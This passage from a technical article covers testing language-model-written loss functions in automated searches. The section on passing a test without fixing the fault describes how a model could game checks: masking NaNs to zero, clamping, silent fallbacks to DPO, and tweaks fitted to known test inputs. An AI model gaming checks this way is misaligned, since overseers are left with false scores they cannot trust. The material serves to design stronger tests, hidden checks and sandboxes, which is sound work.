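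No independent replication seems to have been published. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DiscoPOP as complementary to its own approach, which learns a different part of the training objective on simulated control tasks and then transfers it to language models. Hugging Face still offers the loss in its preference trainer. Its *TRL documentation* says that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on all three tasks, but DPO did slightly better on most of the summarization measures. The documentation also gives settings for reproducing the paper, with β and τ both at 0.05. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the batch size, because the documentation lists 64 pairs per processor and Lu and colleagues used two.

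The trainer exposes τ as a setting, so it is easy to test whether the rising stretch contributes anything. At τ = 0.2 the blend still moves from logistic to exponential, but its slope is negative everywhere and equals −0.37 at the start. Training one model with τ = 0.05 and another with τ = 0.2, over several seeds, would take a few GPU-hours per run. When a candidate fails monotonicity but passes calibration, a search could similarly train both the candidate as written and the nearest version that never rises.

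## Optimizing predictions directly, and what early rejection saves

Tests of the formula can give conflicting results for a candidate, as they do for DiscoPOP, which fails monotonicity but passes calibration. In such cases, a search can test the loss without a network by adjusting the predictions directly to minimize it, then measuring whether they improve on the metric on which the final model should do well. This test requires only that metric, not a list of properties.

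### Minimizing a loss without a network

Li and colleagues designed the test for AutoLoss-Zero, their 2021 search over random formulas for computer vision. An untrained network makes predictions for five random training samples. Gradient descent with momentum then adjusts those predictions for 500 steps, using the gradient of the candidate loss. The candidate's score is the average gain in the metric:

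g = average over the samples of (metric after − metric before)

The search rejects the candidate if g is below 0.6. The network runs only once, to produce the starting predictions, so a single GPU can test 500 to 1,000 losses a minute.

For a preference loss that depends on x alone, the predictions are the x values and a suitable metric is the share of pairs with x > 0. This code uses the AutoLoss-Zero settings and starts every pair at x = 0, as real training does:

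```python
def minimize_directly(f):
    x = torch.zeros(5, requires_grad=True)
    opt = torch.optim.SGD([x], lr=0.001, momentum=0.9)
    for _ in range(500):
        opt.zero_grad()
        f(x).sum().backward()
        opt.step()
    return x.detach()
```

| Loss | x after 500 steps | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5 | all |
| Squared (IPO) | 1.0 | all |
| PADLL | 1.4 | all |
| max(0, −x) | 0 | none |
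| Reversed label smoothing | −0.14 | none |
| DiscoPOP | −0.12 | none |

The test rejects the reversed loss and the loss with a corner at zero. It accepts the squared loss and PADLL, which a monotonicity test would reject. But it also rejects DiscoPOP, and starting from other values of x doesn't help, because every pair that starts below x = 0.072 ends in the dip at −0.119. In real training, updates for other pairs can carry a pair over the peak, but they can't here because the test moves each prediction separately. A search should therefore examine a failing candidate's curve before rejecting it.

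The threshold also needs adjusting for preference losses. If the starting values of x are spread evenly around zero, half the pairs are already correct and the largest possible gain is 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would then reject even DPO. A high score also doesn't guarantee good results on other metrics, and some of AutoLoss-Zero's final losses did badly on those.

### Recognizing duplicates

AutoLoss-Zero also avoids training equivalent losses twice. It computes the size of each candidate's gradient with respect to the predictions on the five samples. If the sizes for two losses agree to two significant digits on all five, the search treats the losses as equivalent and reuses the earlier score. This identifies log(1 + exp(−x)) and −log σ(x) as the same loss, although their code looks different. It also matches losses that differ only by a constant.

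The choice of samples matters for preference losses. The hinge and exponential losses both have a slope of −1 at x = 0, so a test that used only pairs from the start of training, when x = 0, would wrongly mark them as duplicates. Samples spread from x = −5 to x = 5 would show the difference. Comparing signed slopes rather than gradient sizes also keeps a loss from being confused with its negative.

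Morgan and Hougen (2024), in *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*, compare whole loss curves. They rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 and reject a candidate whose curve lies within a distance of 0.01 of one already in the population. Rescaling makes f and 2f duplicates, whereas AutoLoss-Zero treats them as different. Which treatment is better depends on the optimizer. Doubling the loss doubles every step in plain gradient descent, but it changes very little with Adam, a common optimizer for language models, because Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients.

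Some searches compare the code as text. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), a study of network designs written by a language model, uses MinHash, a method for finding nearly identical documents. Text comparison is useful for catching copied code, but it could easily miss that two differently written versions of the DPO loss are the same.

### Savings in searches over random formulas

The best measurements of what early rejection saves come from searches that assembled losses from random mathematical operations, without a language model. Li and colleagues counted how many losses AutoLoss-Zero could cover in 48 hours on object detection, adding one filter at a time:

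| Filters in use | Losses covered in 48 hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 300 | 1 |
| Direct minimization | about 210,000 | 700 |
| The above, plus duplicate detection | about 320,000 | 1,000 |
| The above, plus stopping runs with NaN or infinite losses | about 1.5 million | 5,000 |

Most of those 1.5 million losses never reached training. A 700-fold speed-up implies that only about one candidate in 700 passed the direct minimization test. The last filter stops a run if its loss becomes invalid in the first 20 steps. It made the search five times faster, so such runs must have been taking up about four fifths of the remaining training time. A loss can therefore improve predictions when they are optimized directly and still fail almost immediately when used to train a network.

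The benefit also depended on the task. For image segmentation, which needed one loss, evolution without filters eventually found good candidates. Object detection needed four losses at once, and without the direct minimization test the search found nothing that scored above zero in a reasonable time.

Liu and colleagues directly measured the effect of property checks in CSE-Autoloss, their search for object detection losses. Random search over its operations found about one acceptable loss in 100,000. They then used an evolutionary search that started from a hand-designed loss and changed it at random. Rejecting candidates that returned NaN or infinity made this search about ten times faster.

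They added two more filters. The first required monotonicity and a fading gradient. The second used each remaining candidate loss to train a model on 80 images, one per category in the dataset, and compared the model's accuracy with that of a model trained with the previous generation's best loss.

| Search | Losses evaluated | Wall-clock hours | Best average precision (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 8,000 | 37.8 |
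| Evolution | 5,000 | 500 | 38.2 |
| Evolution with property checks | 700 | not given | not given |
| Evolution with property checks and 80-image training | 50 | 26 | 38.2 |

The property checks removed 86% of the losses, and the small training test removed 93% of the rest. The losses removed by the training test may include working ones, because a loss could fail that test by scoring below the previous best.

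The number of evaluations fell 100-fold, but the time only 19-fold. Evaluations averaged six minutes in the unfiltered evolutionary search and about half an hour in the filtered one, probably because many broken losses in the unfiltered search stopped early. Counting rejected candidates can therefore overstate the time saved.

Both evolutionary searches reached an AP of 38.2, so the filters did not lower the best AP in this comparison. The filters may still have rejected good losses. With thousands of candidates, the search has many chances to find another loss that works equally well.

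### Repairing candidates and placing the filters

Some later searches repair faulty candidates instead of rejecting them. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes EvoMAL, which evolves 25 formulas at a time for 50 generations. In early generations, often more than half the formulas left out either the prediction or the correct answer. EvoMAL fixes such a formula by replacing one randomly chosen input with an operation that uses both. It also replaces division, logarithms and square roots with versions designed not to return undefined values.

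EvoMAL then looks up each formula in a table of earlier ones. About 10% have the same operations in the same arrangement as an earlier formula, so the search reuses the earlier score. It tunes the coefficients of the others and applies AutoLoss-Zero's direct minimization and duplicate tests. Unlike AutoLoss-Zero, it rejects a loss only if g is zero or negative. Rejections are most common early in the search, and duplicates are most common near the end. Only about 25% of each generation reaches the final evaluation, a training run of 500 steps.

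Skipping three quarters of the evaluations saved much less than three quarters of the computing time. With a ResNet-18 network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, EvoMAL took 54 hours, compared with about one hour for the same search without coefficient tuning. Tuning therefore took most of the time, and only the lookup table could reject a loss function before it, so the other filters could save little.

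Morgan and Hougen also repair some candidate losses. Their search plots the loss against the predicted probability of the correct answer and requires a single lowest point. If the curve rises throughout or has a peak in the middle, the search flips the sign of the loss. It rejects a valley-shaped curve if the lowest point is at a probability within 1% of 0.5.

Flipping the sign would not repair the reversed label-smoothing loss from the 2024 search. That loss has its minimum at x ≈ −0.2, and its negative has no lower bound. Replacing x with −x would move the minimum to x ≈ 0.2, but the intended loss has its minimum at x ≈ 2.2. This version would pass a sign test, but training would stop increasing x far too early. When a language model wrote the code, it is probably better to send back the failing slope and ask for a correction.

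Even after these checks, most of Morgan and Hougen's candidates failed in training. The search first used each candidate to train a small network for 800 steps, and the network had to classify at least 37% of the training images correctly. Guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. Candidates that passed were then used to train a larger network. The search completed 2,000 iterations in 100 hours, and 29% of them passed this training stage.

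### Why language models change the savings

A language model starts from losses that already work, so its candidates should fail far less often than random formulas. GPT-4 had the DPO loss in its prompt, and most of the seven losses that Lu and colleagues catalogued combine familiar logistic, exponential and hinge curves. *DiscoGen* (2026) reports a more recent example, a language-modeling loss that an automated agent found. This loss combines a margin from face recognition with label smoothing and an entropy term, so it both encourages and penalizes certainty.

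If a fraction q of candidates is faulty, a search without tests needs an average of 1/(1 − q) training runs for each sound candidate. A perfect test that took no compute would reduce this to one run. For random formulas with one acceptable loss in 100,000, such a test could cut the number of training runs by a factor of 100,000, compared with a factor of 1.33 at q = 0.25.

The saving appears smaller still in the printed log from the 2024 search. Of the 14 losses that reached training, one was reversed and one had zero gradient. Rejecting those two before training would have saved 8 of 56 GPU-hours, or 14%.

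False rejections also matter more in these searches. CSE-Autoloss could discard thousands of losses and still find an equally good one, but only one of those 14 candidates beat DPO, and rejecting it would have saved just 4 GPU-hours.

### How often model-written candidates fail

Recent papers report failure rates for several kinds of model-written code, but few report them for loss functions. *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (2025) reports that about 25% of generated programs had invalid code, crashed or exceeded a five-minute limit. The unit test in the 2024 loss search stopped a similar share, four in 18. In *VRPAgent* (2025), a search for vehicle-routing methods, 68% to 90% of the first batch of programs succeeded, depending on the problem. The success rate stayed above 85% in the main search, which built on earlier programs.

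The failure rate also depends on the model and the software around it. In *AlphaLab* (2026), GPT-5.2 failed to produce valid results in 17 of 45 experiments on training a language model quickly, while Claude Opus failed in one of 37. On electricity forecasting, GPT-5.2 failed 55% of the time, mainly because a new version of PyTorch had changed functions that other libraries relied on. On traffic forecasting, both models failed less than 5% of the time. A high failure rate can therefore reflect outdated knowledge of a library rather than poor ideas.

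A search that lets the model repair its code can discard very few candidates. *EliteTable* (2026), a search for programs that control simulated systems, made 30,000 proposals and discarded 41, but it did not measure how much of this was due to the repairs. It used 8,287 repair calls, about 22% of all calls to the model. At most 28% of proposals needed repair, since some needed several repairs.

Duplicates may cause more waste than broken code. In *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026), 18% of the proposed network designs didn't compile and 3% failed a causal check, which tests that outputs don't depend on later inputs. Another 30% were near-duplicates of other designs, which left 49% for the next stage. If loss functions follow the same pattern, comparing their slopes to find duplicates could save more training than any test for faults.

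Most of these figures count crashes and invalid output, which take little computing time to find because the program usually stops at once. A loss with a reversed gradient doesn't stop the program, so it uses all of its allotted computing time. None of these studies measured how often model-written losses have such silent faults, and the two cases in 14 from 2024 are too few for a reliable estimate.

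### Short training runs as a test

A short training run can find faults that appear only when the loss, the network and the data come together. Ray, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle*, describe one that LinkedIn uses on models and training code written by AI agents. Their trainability probe runs for 30 steps on one GPU, with 256 examples per step. It checks that gradients reach the parameters, that the loss falls and that the outputs remain numerically stable. It also flags:

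- infinite or NaN gradients
- outputs that are nearly constant or stuck at an extreme
- an unusually low loss at the start
- parts of the model that don't fit together

A 5% fall in the loss earns full credit, and a smaller fall can still pass. If a check fails, the agent receives the evidence and revises the code. The median was four rounds of generation, testing and repair. Of 115 attempts, 92 completed full-scale training, and 77 of those produced models that met the quality requirements. Ray and colleagues don't report how many faults the probe itself caught, so these results don't show how much computing time it saved.

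The probe suits established losses better than newly invented ones. The reversed label-smoothing loss would probably pass, because training reduces it, though by less than 1%. The GRPO loss could fail even when the code is correct, since its value can stay at zero while the model improves. For a new loss, the probe should also measure the target metric, such as the share of pairs ranked correctly or the average reward.

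A probe that starts only from an untrained model can miss faults that appear later in training. *AutoPref* therefore gives each candidate two short runs, one from a randomly initialized model and one from a partly trained model, and averages their improvements over a standard loss. Before these runs, it checks that each gradient changes sign when the preferred and rejected solutions are swapped. A loss that pushed every pair in the wrong direction would also pass this check, but the short runs should expose it.

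Short runs are much less reliable for ranking losses that work. Morgan and Hougen searched for losses using short runs of a small network, then trained a large network with each of the 30 best. The rankings on the two networks had a correlation of only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One loss was more accurate than cross-entropy on the small network (58.8% against 58.5%) but less accurate on the large one (94.5% against 95.8%). Using the large network with smaller images for the short runs raised the correlation to 0.51.

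Short runs can also favor losses with larger gradients, which act like a higher learning rate. Raymond and colleagues suspect this is why some of their losses had a large lead in 500-step runs but only a small one after full training. A search can reduce this bias by trying each loss at several learning rates. Even so, a 30-step probe is safer as a pass-or-fail test than as a score.

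## Where the tests go in the search loop

The short training run takes far longer than any other test, so it goes last. The rest can run in about a minute on a CPU, before the candidate uses a GPU. The times in this table are rough estimates for a preference loss, with PyTorch and SymPy already loaded.

| Stage | Rough time | On failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the code and run it once in a sandbox | under 1 second | return the error text |
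| Check the shape of the output | milliseconds | return the expected and actual shapes |
| Look for infinity and NaN on ordinary inputs | milliseconds | return the failing input |
| Random property tests | a few seconds | return the simplest failing input if the property is required, otherwise add a note |
| Symbolic derivation and gradient comparison | seconds, with a limit of a minute | return a confirmed mismatch, note an "unknown" |
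| Low-precision sweep | about 1 second | return unstable code for a rewrite, note a formula that overflows |
| Direct optimization | under 1 second | check calibration, and reject if that fails too |
| Short training | 10 minutes or more | reject |

"Return" means the language model receives the evidence and may revise its code a limited number of times, perhaps three, before the search rejects the candidate. A note stays with the candidate through training so that whoever reads the results can see it.

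Most of this order comes from dividing each test's running time by the share of candidates it rejects, then running the test with the lowest ratio first. Suppose test A takes time a and rejects a share p of candidates, while test B takes time b and independently rejects a share q. Running A first takes a + (1 − p)b on average, and running B first takes b + (1 − q)a, so A should go first if a/p is less than b/q. A one-second test that rejects 5% of candidates has a ratio of 20 seconds, while a ten-minute training run that rejects half of them has a ratio of 1,200 seconds. The low-precision sweep is an exception because it needs a reliable formula to compare with, so it runs after the slower symbolic stage.

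The early stages take little time, so after one fails, a search can run any others that still make sense and return all the failures together. After each revision, it should start again from the first stage, because fixing one fault can introduce another. For example, the revision that fixed the shape of GPT-4's label-smoothing loss also reversed its gradient.

Training can also have several stages. In RLDiscover, the system that rewrites reinforcement learning programs, Li and colleagues measured about 9 minutes for a short first run, 78 minutes for a longer one and 5 hours for the final evaluation. Only about 8% of programs reached the second stage. The researchers warn that the first run can discard programs that learn slowly at first but do well later.

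The sandbox should prevent a candidate from changing the tests or the recorded scores. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which a coding agent looks for settings that make training faster without changing what the model learns. In the main experiments, the agent can write only to its own working directory, and a separate program checks every job it sends to the cluster.

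### What to send back

GPT-4 received only the low score of that reversed loss, so it attributed the failure to the idea. A property test could have reported that at β = 0.05 and ρ = 0, raising ρ raises the loss. That input is simple enough to check by hand, and the failure there suggests an error in the code rather than in the idea. The test report should also include the largest violation found.

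If a note describes non-monotonicity as a failure, the model that wrote the loss will probably remove the upward turn, even if the turn was deliberate, as it is in IPO. The search can withhold such notes or label them as observations that need no repair.

Ray and colleagues use both kinds of response at LinkedIn. When their agent converts an older model to PyTorch, failed checks return scores and diagnostic evidence for repair. A conversion that scores below 90 out of 100 can go on to full training only if an engineer approves it. They have not tested whether that threshold predicts the results of full training.

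POISE, the system that develops variants of GRPO, starts filtering proposals before it writes any code. It drafts several, ranks them by logical consistency, feasibility, novelty and expected improvement, and implements the highest-ranked one. It then compares the code with the proposal, but Xia and colleagues don't list the individual checks or give the limit on corrections.

Some very poor algorithms still reached full training. With 32 attempts per problem, a model trained with a variant called GCE-GRPO solved 1.2% of a set of AMC competition problems, compared with 84.3% for GRPO. Either the check missed a fault in the code or the idea itself was bad, which comparing the code with the proposal can't reveal.

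### Passing a test without fixing the fault

A model that sees a failed test can change the result of the test and leave the fault in place. For example, the original DiscoPOP code returns NaN at x = −100 in fp32. A model told to remove the NaN might write this:

```python
ok = x > -88
safe = torch.where(ok, x, 0.0)
loss = torch.where(ok, discopop(safe), 0.0)
```

The loss and its gradient are now finite everywhere, so the code passes any test for NaN. But at x = −100 both are zero, when the loss should be 100 and its slope −1. The worst-ranked pairs therefore get zero loss, as if they were ranked perfectly, and have no effect on training. A test can catch this by comparing two bad pairs. The loss at x = −100 must be higher than the loss at x = −80, but this code returns 0 for the first and 80 for the second.

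PyTorch's `nan_to_num` function is an even simpler way to replace the NaN with zero. It fixes only the value, because backpropagation multiplies its zero gradient by the infinite exponential, which gives NaN again. A test that checks both the value and the gradient would catch this error.

CELL, the equal blend of logistic and exponential losses, breaks a limit of 100 on the size of its slope. A language model could satisfy the limit by clamping the loss at 100. The clamp takes effect at x ≈ −5.27, where the slope is about −98, so the slope never exceeds the limit. The clamped loss also never rises with x, so it passes the monotonicity test. But every pair with x below about −5.27, or ρ below about −105 at β = 0.05, has zero gradient.

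The counter-test requires a nonzero slope at x = −20. A proper repair would continue the curve below x = −5 as a straight line with a slope of about −75, so that badly ranked pairs still receive a gradient in the right direction.

A candidate loss function can wrap its new formula in a `try` block and return the DPO loss if the formula raises an error. If the formula always raises an error, the candidate passes every test that DPO passes, and the search records DPO's score for the new formula.

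Li and colleagues look for silent fallbacks of this kind in each winning program. They reload it, confirm that all five component functions are present, compare its code with the starting program and check that they can reproduce its score. They also read the winning programs for signs of cheating.

Different code does not always mean different behavior. All 17 winning programs for SAC, one of the three algorithms studied, contain a branch that never runs under SAC. For a loss function, comparing outputs is more reliable than comparing code. Evaluating the candidate and DPO at a few points from x = −5 to x = 5 reveals a candidate that always falls back to DPO. This takes milliseconds, so a search can check every candidate.

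### Keeping some tests hidden

No study of loss searches seems to have measured how often models fit their code to the tests, so the case for hiding tests rests on reasoning rather than data. Tests with fixed inputs are the easiest to fit. For example, the loss max(0, −x) has no gradient at x = 0 in PyTorch, so it fails a test that checks for one there. A model that knows about this test could write max(0, 10⁻⁶ − x) instead, which has a slope of −1 at zero but is flat once x passes one millionth.

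The direct optimization test would also accept this loss. Momentum carries each x to about 0.01, so the test counts every pair as correctly ranked. With the same settings, DPO reaches 1.5. A hidden requirement that x reach at least 0.1 would reject the loss.

A model cannot repair a fault found by a hidden test, because it gets no information about the fault. If the search reveals the failure, the test is no longer hidden. Even unexplained rejections leak some information about the test over hundreds of candidates, because later proposals build on the ones that survived.

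A reasonable compromise is to tell the model each required property in words but hide the test inputs and tolerances. The model can see the property because it is part of the specification, and the search is meant to produce loss functions that satisfy it everywhere. Hiding the inputs and tolerances makes it harder for the model to write a loss function that passes only the specific tests. Using new random inputs for each revision serves the same purpose, though the search should still rerun the input that failed before.

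Once a test has guided repairs, passing it is weaker evidence. Ray and colleagues measure final quality separately, after full training, rather than treating the scores that guide their agent's repairs as independent estimates of how well the new model matches the old one. Li and colleagues found a related bias when they retrained winning programs for two other algorithms, PPO and DQN. On seven of nine tasks, the new score was lower than the winning score from the search, by up to 0.071 on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1.

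### Testing the tests

Mutation testing, a method from software engineering, can measure how well the tests work by putting known faults into a correct loss and counting how many the tests catch. The table shows what six tests from the earlier stages would find. The sign test rejects only positive slopes and draws x between −10 and 10. The gradient comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic over the same range and includes x = 0.

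| Injected fault | Sign of slope | Double β, halve ρ | Same shift under both models | Infinity or NaN at x = −100 | Direct optimization | Derived gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x flipped | caught | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Answers swapped in the reference model only | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| β left out | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed | caught |
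| Curve replaced by max(0, −x) | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Detach dropped from a weight σ(−x) | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| `log(sigmoid(x))` in place of `logsigmoid(x)` | missed | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed |

The correct version in the fifth row is the DPO loss multiplied by a detached weight. The other rows start from the plain DPO loss. Swapping the answers in both models would have the same effect as flipping the sign of x, so the table shows a swap only in the reference model.

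That swap is easy to miss. If the reference log-probabilities are −40 for the preferred answer and −38 for the rejected one, the faulty code computes ρ = −4 at the start of training instead of 0. At β = 0.05, the slope is −0.55 instead of −0.50. If the tester gives both answers the same reference log-probability, the swap has no effect on the loss, so even the gradient comparison can't detect it.

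Only the derived gradient catches the dropped detach, so the search would miss this fault without an independent formula for the loss. Wen and colleagues require independent references in Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking training code. These come from sources such as a model's official release, a mathematical result or a separate calculation, never from the code under test. For a new loss, a second language model could derive the formula from the written rationale without seeing the code. This is weaker than an outside reference because the rationale may be wrong.

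Besides its noise-based limits and injected faults, Plumbline has two rules for passing a check, and both would also suit a loss search. A value that rounding cannot change must match its reference exactly, and a comparison that cannot finish counts as inconclusive or not evaluated, never as a pass. In a loss search, the second rule would keep an "unknown" from SymPy recorded as unknown, even if the candidate goes on to training. Coding agents operate Plumbline and choose which checks to run, but they cannot change how a given version judges results. A person confirms each problem the agents report.

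Plumbline fills every parameter with NaN before loading a model's weights, so any parameter that the loader skips is easy to see. A tester can likewise put NaN in the reference model's log-probabilities. If the loss is still an ordinary number, the candidate loss doesn't use them. Some preference losses leave out the reference model on purpose, so the tester should note this result but not reject the candidate because of it.

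Fan and colleagues published a full count for ATTUNE's gate, which has two checks. The first happens before a run and refuses settings known to change what the model learns or to trigger a bug. It lets unfamiliar settings through and lists them for a person to review. The second happens after the run. It compares the loss at the first training step with that of the original settings and rejects a difference of more than 5%.

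| Known cases | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Sound runs | 460 of 460 |
| Faulty settings | 29 of 29 |
| Code faults that change the model's predictions | 5 of 5 |
| Code faults that change the updates | 0 of 9 |

The 29 of 29 result is limited evidence for the check, because nineteen of those cases were the same kind of fault, an uneven division of the model's layers among processors, and the check rejects only faults already on its list. The zero for the first loss value is more informative. That value is computed before any update, so eight of the nine faults left it unchanged. The ninth changed it by 2.0%, about as much as the largest harmless change did.

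The size of the first gradient was no better as a test, because harmless changes moved it by −68% to +907%. Testing the loss function alone avoids this problem because it measures the gradient with respect to the log-probabilities, before the network and the hardware affect it.

### False alarms

Injecting faults reveals which ones a test misses, but measuring its false alarms requires running it on correct losses too. Fan and colleagues measured false alarms for a check from NVIDIA's training software that compares the loss curves of two runs. They trained one model 27 times with the same settings and compared each run with each of the other 26, for a total of 702 comparisons. The check wrongly failed 151 of them, or 22%. The model's loss spikes during the first ten steps, and that noise can trigger a false alarm.

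ATTUNE therefore reports the result of this check but never rejects a candidate because of it. The false alarm rate depends on the model, since 132 sound runs on other models all passed the same check. Before comparing a candidate's training curve with DPO's, a loss search should compare DPO runs with different seeds to each other. Five such runs would give 20 comparisons and take 20 GPU-hours at the 2024 search's rate.

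False alarms also add up across tests. If each of eight tests independently rejects 3% of good losses, a search that requires a loss to pass all eight rejects 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, of good losses.

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect from stricter testing in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs written by another language model, keeping only programs that passed tests also written by a model. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised the share of benchmark problems the trained model solved on its first attempt by about 3 percentage points. Requiring three or four lowered it again, because the extra tests mostly removed harder problems.

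Improving the tests helped more than adding tests. Tests aimed at edge cases improved the result by 3 points over simple tests, and tests written so that at least one candidate program would fail added another point. Gureja and colleagues were choosing training data rather than loss functions, but tests can also wrongly reject good candidates in a loss search, where the unusual candidates are often the ones worth finding. The search should therefore use a new test to reject candidates only if the test catches an injected fault that the existing tests miss and passes the established losses.

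## Faults that pass the tests

A loss function can pass every test of its formula and code and still train a bad model. The tests set the log-probabilities of the two answers separately, but in training both come from one network and change together. The tests also don't check the goal, the optimizer or the rest of the training program. A search that uses these tests may therefore accept losses that train badly and reject losses that would have worked, such as DiscoPOP.

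### How the preferred answer can lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the two answers only through ρ, the preferred answer's gain in log-probability minus the rejected answer's. Suppose training moves the log-probability of the preferred answer from −40 to −43 and that of the rejected one from −38 to −50. The gains are −3 and −12, so ρ = −3 − (−12) = 9. At β = 0.05 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.493, even though the preferred answer has become about 20 times less likely.

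The slopes of the loss are correct here, negative for the preferred log-probability and positive for the rejected one. The fault arises because the two answers share parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter, and raising it increases the preferred log-probability at a rate of 1 and the rejected one at a rate of 3. Then ρ falls as the parameter rises, so gradient descent lowers the parameter. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces the preferred log-probability by 0.1 and the rejected one by 0.3, so ρ rises by 0.2 and the loss falls, but both answers become less likely.

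Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the general rule. Let a be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to all the parameters, and b the same for the rejected answer. One small step of gradient descent on the DPO loss for a single pair changes the log-probabilities by about

preferred: c(a·a − a·b)

rejected: c(a·b − b·b)

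where c is positive and a·b multiplies matching entries and adds the products. In the one-parameter example, these are c(1 − 3) and c(3 − 9). The first change minus the second is c|a − b|², which is never negative, so ρ cannot fall. But the preferred answer loses probability whenever a·b exceeds a·a. That requires the rejected answer's gradient to be the larger of the two and to point in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues often found the larger gradient on the rejected answer, and they show that gradients overlap more when the answers share more tokens. The opposite case also occurs. If a·b exceeds b·b, both answers become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected one is unsafe.

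For any loss that depends on x alone, c equals −ηβf′(x), where η is the learning rate, and the curve f appears nowhere else. Replacing the DPO loss with another falling curve therefore changes how fast the preferred answer gains or loses probability on that pair, but not whether it gains or loses. In a batch, the curve has some influence because it also sets how much each pair counts, but a search over curves is still unlikely to remove the fault.

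A metamorphic relation can show whether a loss fails to detect that both answers have become less likely. Subtracting 10 from the trained model's log-probabilities for both answers leaves ρ unchanged, so every loss that depends on x alone returns the same value. DPOP, a variant of DPO, returns a higher value because it adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. A search should record a failure of this test but not reject the loss for it, because the DPO loss also fails.

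### Likelihood displacement in practice

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training lowers the loss. The paper calls it benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, and the effect can be harmless or harmful. Both cases occurred in experiments that trained a model on a single prompt, which asked for a one-word reply on whether it agreed with a statement. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, averaged over ten prompts at the point of the largest fall. This was harmless because other spellings of "yes" became more likely. When OLMo-1B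 was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the words that became more likely included "Yes", which reverses the intended answer.

The model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word. Training pushes the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, so the result can point toward an unrelated or opposite word.

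The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to teach two models to refuse unsafe requests, which both already did most of the time. They had each model write two answers to every prompt and labeled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

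Filtering the training data worked best. The researchers scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, and training on only the 5% with the lowest scores avoided the drop. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer also avoided it, but left refusal rates lower than filtering did. The researchers add that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless in that setting.

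Later papers have extended the finding and disputed the remedy. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers lose probability on test data too. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several groups that attribute the drop to pairs of similar answers, though they measure similarity differently. It also cites others that found that DPO harms math and reasoning performance. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps them and outperformed both DPOP and a direct reward for the preferred answer.

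Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a related fault in GRPO. They applied one update for each question, measured how much the probability of the correct answers changed, and restored the model before the next question. On many questions the probability rose little, and on some it fell. The wrong answers to these questions were often nearly right, so penalizing all their tokens also penalized steps that the correct answers shared. Removing all the penalties generally raised the probability of the correct answers more, but lowered average performance by 1.3%.

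*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a test that needs no training. The DPO loss derives from a training problem that penalizes drift from the reference model. The penalty uses a function g(t), where t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. For DPO, g(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37. The paper proves that the same loss also follows from a flawed version of the training problem. Under mild conditions, every best solution to that version cuts the probability of each answer in the training data to at most 0.37 times its old value.

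Avoiding this requires the minimum of g to lie at 1 or above, which computer algebra can check. But Pipano and colleagues prove only that this condition is necessary, not sufficient, and a loss written by a language model may not come from any such penalty.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, meets the condition with g(t) = (log t)²/2. It replaces each answer's gain in log-probability, s, with s × exp(−s) before taking the difference. This function peaks at s = 1, so once the preferred answer is more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start, any further increase in its probability raises the loss. A search that required monotonicity would therefore reject a loss designed to resist displacement.

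### Length bias from adding up tokens

Because log-probabilities are summed over tokens, long answers have more influence on ρ. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The preferred answer gains 3 and the rejected one gains 1, so ρ = 2 and the loss falls, even though the change per token is the same in both answers. If the preferred answer is the shorter one, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 has the same effect. If the log-probabilities were averaged over tokens instead, ρ would be 0 in both cases.

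Length also contributes to displacement. In the pairs that Razin and colleagues found most harmful, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. Their similarity score sums products of the model's internal states at the tokens of the two answers. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of these products were positive on one dataset, so a longer rejected answer usually raises the score.

A property test that compares two pairs with the same change per token but different lengths can show whether a loss adds or averages over tokens, but not which is better. Averaging reduces the influence of each token in a long answer, and raters may prefer a long answer because it is more complete. Yuan and colleagues list averaging and an explicit length penalty among the remedies others have proposed, and choosing between them is a decision about the objective.

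### A loss that fits the wrong target

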